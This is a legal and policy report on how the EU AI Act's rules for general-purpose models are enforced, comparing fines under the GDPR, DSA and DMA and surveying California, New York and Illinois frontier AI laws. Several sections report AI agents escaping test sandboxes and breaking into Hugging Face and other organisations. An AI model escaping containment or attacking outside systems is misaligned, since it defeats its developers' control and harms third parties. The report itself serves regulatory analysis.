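Using the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If Marlow's turnover doubled to €40 billion in the year of the fine, the €600 million cap would be only 1.5% of that year's turnover. The cap also depends on whose turnover counts. Christoph uses the whole group's revenue to estimate that Alphabet could face a fine of more than €9 billion. But Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention its parent company, so a developer that is a subsidiary might argue for a smaller base.

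These figures are maximums, and the article sets no minimum or scale for calculating the fine. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate. The fine must also be large enough to deter. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made during the investigation or in a code of practice. Signing the Code would probably help a company that had mostly kept to it, but the wording does not rule out a larger fine for a company that broke its commitments.

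A company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over the amount, so it can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

### Are there daily penalties?

There appear to be no periodic penalty payments for breaches of the model rules. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors that determine the amount, and the implementing regulation uses the term in its time limits, but neither text gives the Commission the power to impose one on a model provider. The references may be left over from drafting, and a court would be unlikely to treat them as creating a penalty.

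Daily penalties do exist for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments* allows up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply. For a company with Marlow's €20 billion turnover, that would be about €2.7 million a day.

The same developer can fall under both sets of rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. If Marlow ignored a formal decision demanding information about its chatbot, the AI Office could increase the penalty every day. But if the ignored request was about the model inside the chatbot, the Commission could only fine Marlow under Article 101 or restrict the model.

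### Does the AI Office have the staff and the reach?

The AI Office may struggle to use all of these powers. Christoph describes the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030. That figure is an outside estimate, but the office can do little with full access to a model's weights unless it has people who know how to use it.

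A recital in the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls on the Commission to give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The recital is not binding and leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. The Omnibus also added to the office's workload by making it the sole supervisor of many AI systems, including those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks it to investigate one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will.

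The office can recover the full cost of enforcement from operators of AI systems that break the rules. The articles on models contain no similar provision, so the EU budget has to cover the cost of evaluating a frontier model. The Commission can reduce its need for computing power by requiring the developer to host the model and provide enough speed and capacity for the tests.

The Act covers providers established outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but the Commission has no power to enter a developer's offices or data centres when investigating a model. The AI Office's new inspection powers apply to AI systems, and only to premises in the EU. If Marlow kept its weights on servers in Texas, evaluators would need Marlow to give them access, whether they worked remotely or on site.

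If Marlow refused, the Commission could fine it and restrict its model in the EU. That threat is serious for a company with many European customers, but much less so for one willing to leave the EU market. Withdrawing a model from the market would also do little if anyone can download its weights, since the Commission cannot recall existing copies.

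## What has the Commission done since August 2026?

By 4 December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had sent developers requests for information but had announced no fines, no orders to change or withdraw a model, and no findings that a provider had broken the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

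### The year before enforcement

The AI Office held informal compliance dialogues with providers before it could punish them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the Office's approach in that period very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he saw the dialogues from the companies' side.

The office was also adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report. In June 2026, Agence Europe had reported that the office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The Commission also opened a complaints tool,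 a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a way for companies that build on someone else's model to report its provider.

Outside groups disagreed with the Commission about how quickly it should use its powers. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and campaigners, including the organisation SaferAI, wrote to the Commission's leaders urging them to use the new powers with resolve. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

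### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, shortly before the powers began, OpenAI was testing two of its models in a cybersecurity environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. ECO reports that there were more than 700 agents. OpenAI disclosed its models' role that month, and Anthropic announced soon afterwards that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests.

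The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had stayed silent about the Hugging Face breach. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

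Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later gave a more favourable account of the companies' conduct, telling journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office. She conceded that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Her account and Benifei's could both be true, since a company can publish a blog post before filing its report. ECO's article gives no dates for the reports, so it does not show whether the companies met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach.

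### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives this date, as does Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A law firm's guide on Mondaq says 29 August, but this is almost certainly wrong. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August, from an interview with Virkkunen, that the Commission had used its new powers that week, and the 29th was a Saturday.

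The requests went to two groups. The AI Office asked the first group, developers of the most advanced models, about their duties under Article 55. It asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

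In August, Virkkunen did not name the companies that had received requests. She told Euractiv that the office had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. In October, Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients.

The second group was larger, with more than 30 companies, and received formal requests about copyright. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the office's informal questions about copyright. The office sent them formal requests after informal ones failed. In both groups, companies could apparently avoid a formal request by cooperating early, although this was not guaranteed.

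Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which is confusing because a provider has to answer any request about a model. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so this may be the Commission's preferred practice rather than a legal requirement.

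The questions about outside evaluators relate to the disagreement over whether the Act requires outside testing. The Commission is entitled to ask them either way, because the answers help show whether a company's testing reflects the state of the art. If most leading developers said they use independent testers to check for dangerous capabilities, the Commission would have better evidence for treating such testing as the standard Article 55 requires.

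### Questions about the incidents

On 9 October, the 60-member scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The panel also discussed self-improving AI systems and whether people can still monitor what models are doing, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. The page mentions no qualified alert from the panel.

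Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen told the panel about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations. The agents had attacked several companies, as well as European, Australian and American websites. So the incidents were not limited to the two companies that the Commission later questioned in more detail.

Sources disagree about when that questioning began. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, says the Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic in October. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) already described an EU investigation of the two companies. Constantin's summary of that report says both had voluntarily handed over documents, and the AI Office sent formal requests after judging them insufficient.

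Virkkunen's own account suggests that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November. In Lisbon the following week, she said it had done so "last Friday", after first sending general questions to the largest companies. Her date is more reliable because she was speaking on the record as the responsible commissioner. The October reports may describe the earlier, general requests. In Dublin on 14 October, she said that those requests covered subjects such as security, external evaluation and monitoring, which match the subjects of the August requests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* also counts two requests to each company, which would fit one in August and one in November. The Commission may still have approached the companies informally in October.

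In November the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. KultureGeek reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, and that it received their replies on 24 November.

Virkkunen said the office had received individual incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. This is a weakness in the Act's reporting system, because a provider can report only the incidents it has noticed, and victims may notice an incident before the provider does.

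By 6 November, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for 96 days, a long time to wait before asking how many break-ins there had been, given that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the first ones by the end of July. Useful answers from the informal exchanges would make the delay easier to defend, but according to Constantin, the AI Office found the voluntary documents inadequate.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

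The Commission may have trouble turning the answers into a case. Article 2 of the Act applies the rules to providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the summer's incidents fall within this exclusion because they happened during tests.

A Commission official gave a different interpretation in Punto Informatico. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

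The two readings give different results only in some cases. Suppose one of Marlow's models escapes from a test:

| Marlow's model | What it does | Lawyers' reading | Official's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU | Breaks into a European company | Covered | Covered |
| Not yet released | Breaks into a European company, with effects on the EU market | Exempt | Covered |
| Not yet released | Breaks into a company elsewhere, with no effect on the EU market | Exempt | Exempt |

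The AI Office's question about which models were involved matters because the exclusion for work before release would not protect a company testing a model it already sold in the EU. The dispute matters most for unreleased models, where the wording of Article 2 favours the lawyers' reading. The exclusion applies until a model is placed on the market, and a model that breaks out of a test has not been supplied to a customer. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "effects on the EU market", but that definition helps determine which duties apply to a model and does not bring an otherwise exempt activity within the Act.

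The official's best textual argument is that Article 2 does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", and an agent attacking a real company is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data on whether it meets the Act's requirements. An accidental escape fits that definition badly. The Commission could still argue that lawmakers exempted laboratory work because it was supposed to stay in the laboratory. A court might find this attractive, but it might want a clearer legal basis before upholding a large fine.

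The lawyers' argument fails if it means that the Act imposes no duties before release. A provider may have to notify the Commission of a powerful model before training starts, and Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest a case of this kind, which would treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would be strongest if the company already sold the model, or an earlier version that legally counts as the same model. If the model were entirely new and unreleased, the company could reply that Article 55 did not yet apply.

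The Code supports the Commission's general approach. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, so the Commission can ask whether they kept their promise to assess the risk of losing control. But because the Code creates no obligations of its own, the Commission cannot use it to apply the Act to an exempt test.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. One possible basis is recital 97, which excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If Marlow ran its customers' accounts with an unreleased model, it would struggle to call that use purely internal. The argument applies less easily to a safety test, although a break-in that exposed personal data might affect people's rights.

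ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026) reports Virkkunen saying in a speech in Dublin that the duties apply to all advanced models placed on the European market, whether the provider is in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco. Her statement addresses where providers are based, but the lawyers' objection concerns when the duties begin, so it does not resolve the dispute.

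Timing could also be a problem, because the Hugging Face breach happened in July and the Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August. The Commission could argue that it is enforcing an existing duty, since Article 55 already applied in July, but a company could answer that the penalty did not yet apply at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure, such as an inadequate risk assessment, continued after 2 August. The problem would not arise if a company gave a misleading answer to one of the Commission's requests after that date.

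### Plans for formal proceedings

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January. It cited anonymous sources familiar with the matter. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. This neither confirms nor contradicts the report, since the Commission can plan proceedings while it assesses the replies.

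Some press reports had been calling the matter an investigation since October. The term is fair in its ordinary sense, because a request for information is an investigative step, but formal proceedings would be a new stage. Opening them would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. Both companies could still respond to its preliminary findings before any fine, and they could argue at length about Article 2.

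The Commission also has political reasons to be careful. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and the proceedings could increase tension with the United States, according to Bloomberg. If the proceedings begin in January, they will still fall within the first six months of enforcement, which Touzet considered decisive, but a fine would probably come much later.

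## How do other EU digital laws punish companies?

The Commission had not fined anyone under the AI Act's model rules by 4 December 2026, so the best guide to how it might do so is how three older laws have been enforced. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced by national regulators, governs the use of personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and, if they are very large, to assess the wider risks of their services. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how a few "gatekeepers", such as Apple and Google, can treat competitors and customers. The Commission enforces the DMA and supervises the largest platforms under the DSA. All three laws allow larger fines than the AI Act's model rules, but the Commission's DMA fines have been little more than 1% of the maximum.

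### The maximum fines

The table applies each law to Marlow, the invented developer with a turnover of €20 billion, assuming that it also runs a very large platform and that the Commission has named it a gatekeeper. Percentages are of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year.

| Law | Main breaches | False or missing information | Each day of continued breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher: €800 million | No separate cap; 2% for failing to cooperate with the regulator: €400 million | None in the regulation itself |
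| DSA | 6%: €1.2 billion | 1%: €200 million | 5% of average daily turnover: €2.7 million |
| DMA | 10%: €2 billion; 20% for a repeat: €4 billion | 1%: €200 million | 5% of average daily turnover: €2.7 million |
| AI Act (models) | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher: €600 million | Same cap: €600 million | Apparently none |

*Google geht gegen EU-Anforderungen zu Android-KI-Zugang vor* (Orru, 2026) gives the DMA's figures for standard fines, fines for repeat breaches and daily penalties. The 20% cap for repeat breaches applies only if a gatekeeper commits the same or a similar breach, concerning the same service, within eight years. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for lesser breaches, such as poor record-keeping, is half the maximum for serious ones.

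The AI Act's model rules have the lowest cap of the four for main breaches, but Marlow's maximum fine for a misleading answer is three times as high under these rules as under the DSA or DMA. If Marlow defied a DMA order for a year, the daily penalties could add up to €1 billion, well above the largest fine it could face under the AI Act's model rules.

### How much have regulators imposed?

| Company and subject | Law | Decision | Time from opening | Fine | Share of maximum |
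|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, data transfers | GDPR | May 2023 | About 33 months | €1.2 billion | About 27% |
| Apple, App Store | DMA | April 2025 | 13 months | €500 million | About 1.4% |
| Meta, advertising | DMA | April 2025 | 13 months | €200 million | About 1.3% |
| X, transparency and design | DSA | December 2025 | Almost 24 months | €120 million | Unclear |
| Google, Search | DMA | July 2026 | 28 months | €460 million | 1.3% |
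| Google, Play store | DMA | July 2026 | 28 months | €430 million | 1.2% |

The shares for Apple and Meta are estimates from their published turnover, converted at average exchange rates.

Apple had restricted app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its store. Meta had made users choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying a subscription. The Commission opened both cases on 25 March 2024, the same day as its cases against Google, which took 15 months longer. The DMA sets a target of 12 months.

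The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes the two breaches. Google displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services more prominently than similar services from other companies. It also kept developers on its Play store from freely directing customers to offers elsewhere.

The Commission later published its reasoning for the Search fine. As PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* explains, the maximum was about €35.6 billion, and the Commission imposed roughly 0.13% of annual turnover, or about eleven hours of revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The only mitigating factor was that this was one of the first decisions under the DMA. Alphabet argued that a novel case should bring no fine at all. The Commission replied that the rule was clear and that the two sides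 had discussed it repeatedly, so Alphabet "could not have been unaware" of the breach. It also said it had no duty to investigate whether the conduct had harmed anyone.

Meta's GDPR fine was a much larger share of the maximum, partly because other regulators could overrule the one leading the case. Ireland's regulator led it because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, and it had not proposed a fine for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Other national regulators objected, and the board on which they all sit ordered Ireland to impose one, with a starting point between 20% and 100% of the maximum. The Commission decides DMA cases alone, so no other regulator can overrule a low fine.

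X's fine was the first under the DSA. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists three breaches: selling blue "verified" badges without properly checking identities, leaving gaps in its public record of advertisements, and restricting researchers' access to data. X was privately held and did not publish its group turnover, so outsiders can only guess what share of turnover the fine represented. A fine of €120 million would be the 6% maximum for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and half the maximum for one with €4 billion. X's fine may therefore have been a far larger share of the maximum than Google's.

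### Appeals, payment and changes in conduct

Apple and Meta contested their DMA fines, and X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its fine. Google said it might appeal. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes Google's later court challenges, which concern separate orders to open Android to competing AI assistants and to share search data.

These disputes can last for years. In 2018, the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion under ordinary competition law over its Android contracts. According to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026), the General Court reduced the fine slightly in 2022, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 2 July 2026. An appeal does not postpone the payment deadline, but until the courts have finished, a company can offer a financial guarantee instead of paying.

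Companies have sometimes changed their conduct faster than that. Apple rewrote its App Store terms for the EU in June 2025, as its 60 days to comply ran out. In December 2025, Meta agreed to let European users choose less personalised advertising. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026, while the company's lawsuit continued.

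Google's record is less clear. Its formal compliance reports of 2025 and 2026 defended its March 2024 measures, and PPC Land notes that the Commission found no further changes. But by the day of the decision, Google was testing new search layouts and had rolled out new terms for Play, which the Commission called "good progress". Google did not concede that the changes were improvements. Its president of global affairs told Reuters that compliance meant removing features such as instant hotel prices (Foo, *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine*).

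The fine alone probably does not explain these changes. Alphabet could also owe up to about €49 million for each day it defied the order, so ten days at the maximum rate would exceed the €460 million fine. The Commission would have to take a further decision before imposing these daily penalties, and Foo reports that Google's progress made that unlikely.

Meta could keep sending data to the United States after receiving the largest GDPR fine on record. Ireland had ordered it to suspend the transfers, but in July 2023, before the deadline, the Commission approved a new EU–US data arrangement that gave Meta a legal basis for them.

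### The cases about generative AI

In December 2024 Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million under the GDPR. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told people too little about this, failed to report a data leak to the authority, and lacked proper age checks. The inquiry began in March 2023, when the authority also blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month.

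The GDPR's maximum fine is never below €20 million, so this fine was at most three-quarters of what the authority could have imposed. OpenAI called it disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The temporary block had worked much faster, with OpenAI adding privacy notices and controls within weeks to restore the service.

The investigation of Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X, is closer to what an AI Act case might look like. From 31 December 2025, X users prompted Grok to undress people in real photographs, including children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. X restricted the feature on 8 January.

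Later that month the Commission opened a formal DSA investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding features that could significantly change the platform's risks. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* notes that the Commission can impose interim measures, accept commitments from X or find a breach.

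Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a potential risk. One of them rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok even if X calls it a separate product, because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Her argument seems right for the version that answered users' requests inside X and published the resulting pictures there. However, the Commission had still not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December, more than ten months after it began.

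X's reports show a weakness in self-assessment that also affects the AI Act. A platform that chooses which parts of its service to assess can leave out the dangerous one. An AI developer can hardly leave out the model it is releasing, but it could define the risks so narrowly that it misses the important ones.

Vergnolle also doubts that Europe needed new rules when it could enforce its existing ones. The AI Act's ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The ban will not settle the case against X, because the pictures spread almost a year before it applied.

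### Do fines deter?

The gap between fines imposed and fines collected is widest in Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. Between 2020 and 2025 the Irish data-protection regulator imposed fines of just over €4 billion and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. It can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, and a company can delay this for years by appealing. The regulator may eventually collect most of the money, but a company can more easily ignore a fine it might have to pay in five years than one due next month.

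Some of the best evidence on how the GDPR changed companies' conduct comes from Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They followed more than 27,000 leading websites and counted the outside technology firms each one used for tasks such as placing advertisements or measuring traffic. These firms often receive visitors' personal data, so using fewer of them reduces a site's legal risk. In the week after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, sites' use of such firms for EU visitors fell by 15%. Overall use had recovered by the end of the year, but use of advertising firms, the category regulators scrutinised most, remained lower.

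That pattern is consistent with deterrence. Companies may have taken precautions while they were unsure how strict regulators would be, then relaxed except where they still expected attention. Other explanations are possible, such as sites briefly removing some tools while they worked out how to use them legally. The study also measures the response to a whole law, so it cannot isolate the effect of any particular fine.

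The cases against Apple, Google and X have a similar limitation. Each company received a fine, an order and the threat of further penalties together, so nobody can tell how much of its response came from the fine. The timing suggests that much of the response came from deadlines and daily penalties.

### The American objection

The US government says that the EU uses these laws to target American companies. After the Google decision, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Reuters that the EU "continues to target the most competitive U.S. companies". Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" them and warned that it would pay "a very big price". In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to support X's lawsuit in the General Court, arguing that the Commission had tried to reach American companies outside its jurisdiction.

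The Commission replies that it applies the same law to everyone who does business in the EU. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called such legislation the EU's "sovereign right" and promised to defend the fine in court with "a lot of evidence" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

All three companies that the Commission had fined under the DMA by July 2026 were American. When it fined the first two, six of the seven gatekeepers were American, and the seventh was ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. If the Commission had picked three of those seven at random, it would have had a 57% chance of picking only American ones. The fines are therefore weak evidence of bias against American companies in choosing whom to punish. A better objection is that the EU wrote the gatekeeper rules to apply above a certain size, knowing that most companies of that size were American.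 The Commission could answer that a law about dominant platforms has to apply to the dominant companies, whatever their nationality.

Ireland has also fined Chinese-owned TikTok €345 million and €530 million under the GDPR, according to RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), a partisan American article that supports retaliation. The article also repeats Trump's figures for what Europe has taken from American firms, including $15 billion from Apple and more than $18 billion from Google. The Apple figure is probably mostly the €13 billion in back taxes that the EU's top court told Ireland to collect in 2024, which was not a fine. Foo puts Google's EU competition penalties at €10.38 billion, or about $11.8 billion.

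On 21 July, before the Google decision, American lawmakers had urged Trump to open a trade investigation of the DMA and DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The investigation would rely on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. Trump said on 24 July that his administration was launching an investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). It had apparently not formally begun by 28 November, when another opinion piece, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to initiate it.

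The United States proposed Section 301 tariffs on the EU and 13 other trading partners in November, but not over the EU's digital laws. Világgazdaság's *Megjött Von der Leyenék válasza Trump újabb vámfenyegetésére* (2026) reports that the proposal followed an investigation into industrial overcapacity.

The threats may still have influenced the Commission. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* summarises a Financial Times report that the threats had affected the Commission's handling of American cases over 18 months and divided its officials. An unnamed official said that the EU avoids "unnecessary provocations" in technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that political pressure stops it opening investigations. Both statements could be true, because a regulator can open a case and then proceed slowly or choose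 a low fine.

### How soon, and how large, might AI Act fines be?

If the Commission opened formal proceedings against an AI developer in December 2026 and moved as fast as it did against Apple and Meta, it would impose a fine in January 2028. At the pace of the Google cases, the fine would come in April 2029. A final court judgment could take several more years.

The size of a fine is harder to predict. If the Commission fined Marlow 0.13% of its turnover, as it did Google for Search, Marlow would pay about €26 million. If it instead fined Marlow the same share of the maximum as Google, the fine would be only about €8 million, because the AI Act's cap for models is lower than the one Google faced. €26 million is the better guess, since the Commission justified Google's fine as a share of turnover. A fine at 27% of the maximum, the level of Meta's GDPR penalty, would be about €163 million.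 The Commission has shown little sign of starting that high, and it might again be lenient because the law is new.

The DMA prohibits fairly specific conduct, which helped the Commission argue that Alphabet must have known it was breaking the rules. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have more trouble proving negligence against a developer that misjudged what "state of the art" testing required. It also has few people for the work. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that only about 35 of the AI Office's staff worked on enforcement. But a neglected test that led to a serious cyberattack would be much graver than a biased page of search results, and gravity is one of the factors that determine an AI Act fine.

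The Commission also cannot threaten a developer with daily penalties for breaking the model rules, although such penalties may have done more than the fines to change Apple's and Google's conduct. Its closest alternative is to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which could cost a developer more than any fine in the table. The Commission may be reluctant to withdraw a model because European businesses would lose access to it too.

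## What do US state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, but by December 2026 only California's was in force. All three require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and their fines are far smaller than those in the EU's digital laws. None of them directly requires red-teaming. Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028, but the auditor checks whether the company followed the rules and does not have to test the company's models.

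New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts three states with comprehensive laws on the same template. Connecticut has a narrower law.

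### Which companies do the laws cover?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including compute used for later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so Marlow's planned model, at 3 × 10^25 operations, would face the EU's heaviest duties but none of California's. New York and Illinois use the same threshold as California.

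A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer, such as Tarn (€100 million turnover), must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the fines in SB 53 apply only to large developers, so Tarn could not be fined under it for breaking these rules.

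The laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition covers a model's development and use as well as its release, so California would have less trouble than the European Commission in applying its law to a model that escapes from a test.

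| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but described "in detail" | Same as California |
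| Report on each new model | Due by release; large developers summarise risk assessments and results | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Duty to test | Only what the framework promises | Only what the framework promises | Only what the framework promises |
| Outside testing or audit | Not required; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Same as California | Same disclosure, plus an annual compliance audit |
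| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous internal channel | No provision in the Act | Protection and confidential channels |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office can penalise missing filings | Attorney general |
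| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

### Must developers test their models?

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, and the use of third parties to assess both. The law doesn't set thresholds or specify tests. The developer must comply with its own framework, so a vaguely worded one gives the attorney general little to enforce.

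SB 53 indirectly requires Marlow to assess risk, even if its framework is vague. The law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document with no method of assessment would probably not comply. Marlow could, however, rely on automated benchmarks or written analysis instead of red-teaming.

The duty to disclose is firmer. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. If no outsider tested the model, Marlow can comply by saying so. It cannot claim tests that never happened, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Two other California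 measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who may act as an outside assessor or auditor.

A developer may also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore abandon a pledge, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, without breaking this rule, as long as it published and explained the change.

New York's wording is slightly stricter. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly's version of the 2026 amendment, requires a developer to describe in detail how it "handles" the same ten subjects. This should make an empty framework harder to defend, but the developer still chooses its own tests. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, can add rules about what they must report or publish.

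Large developers must also file a statement with this office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement includes information such as ownership and contact details. The Act does not require the office to assess the model's safety before accepting the statement, as a licensing scheme might.

### What does the Illinois auditor check?

Illinois's SB 315 requires what the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls an annual compliance audit. The bill's engrossed text, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, predates final passage. It requires the auditor to check compliance with the section on frameworks, model reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and truthful statements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state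 law to mandate "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models", but "compliance audit" is more accurate.

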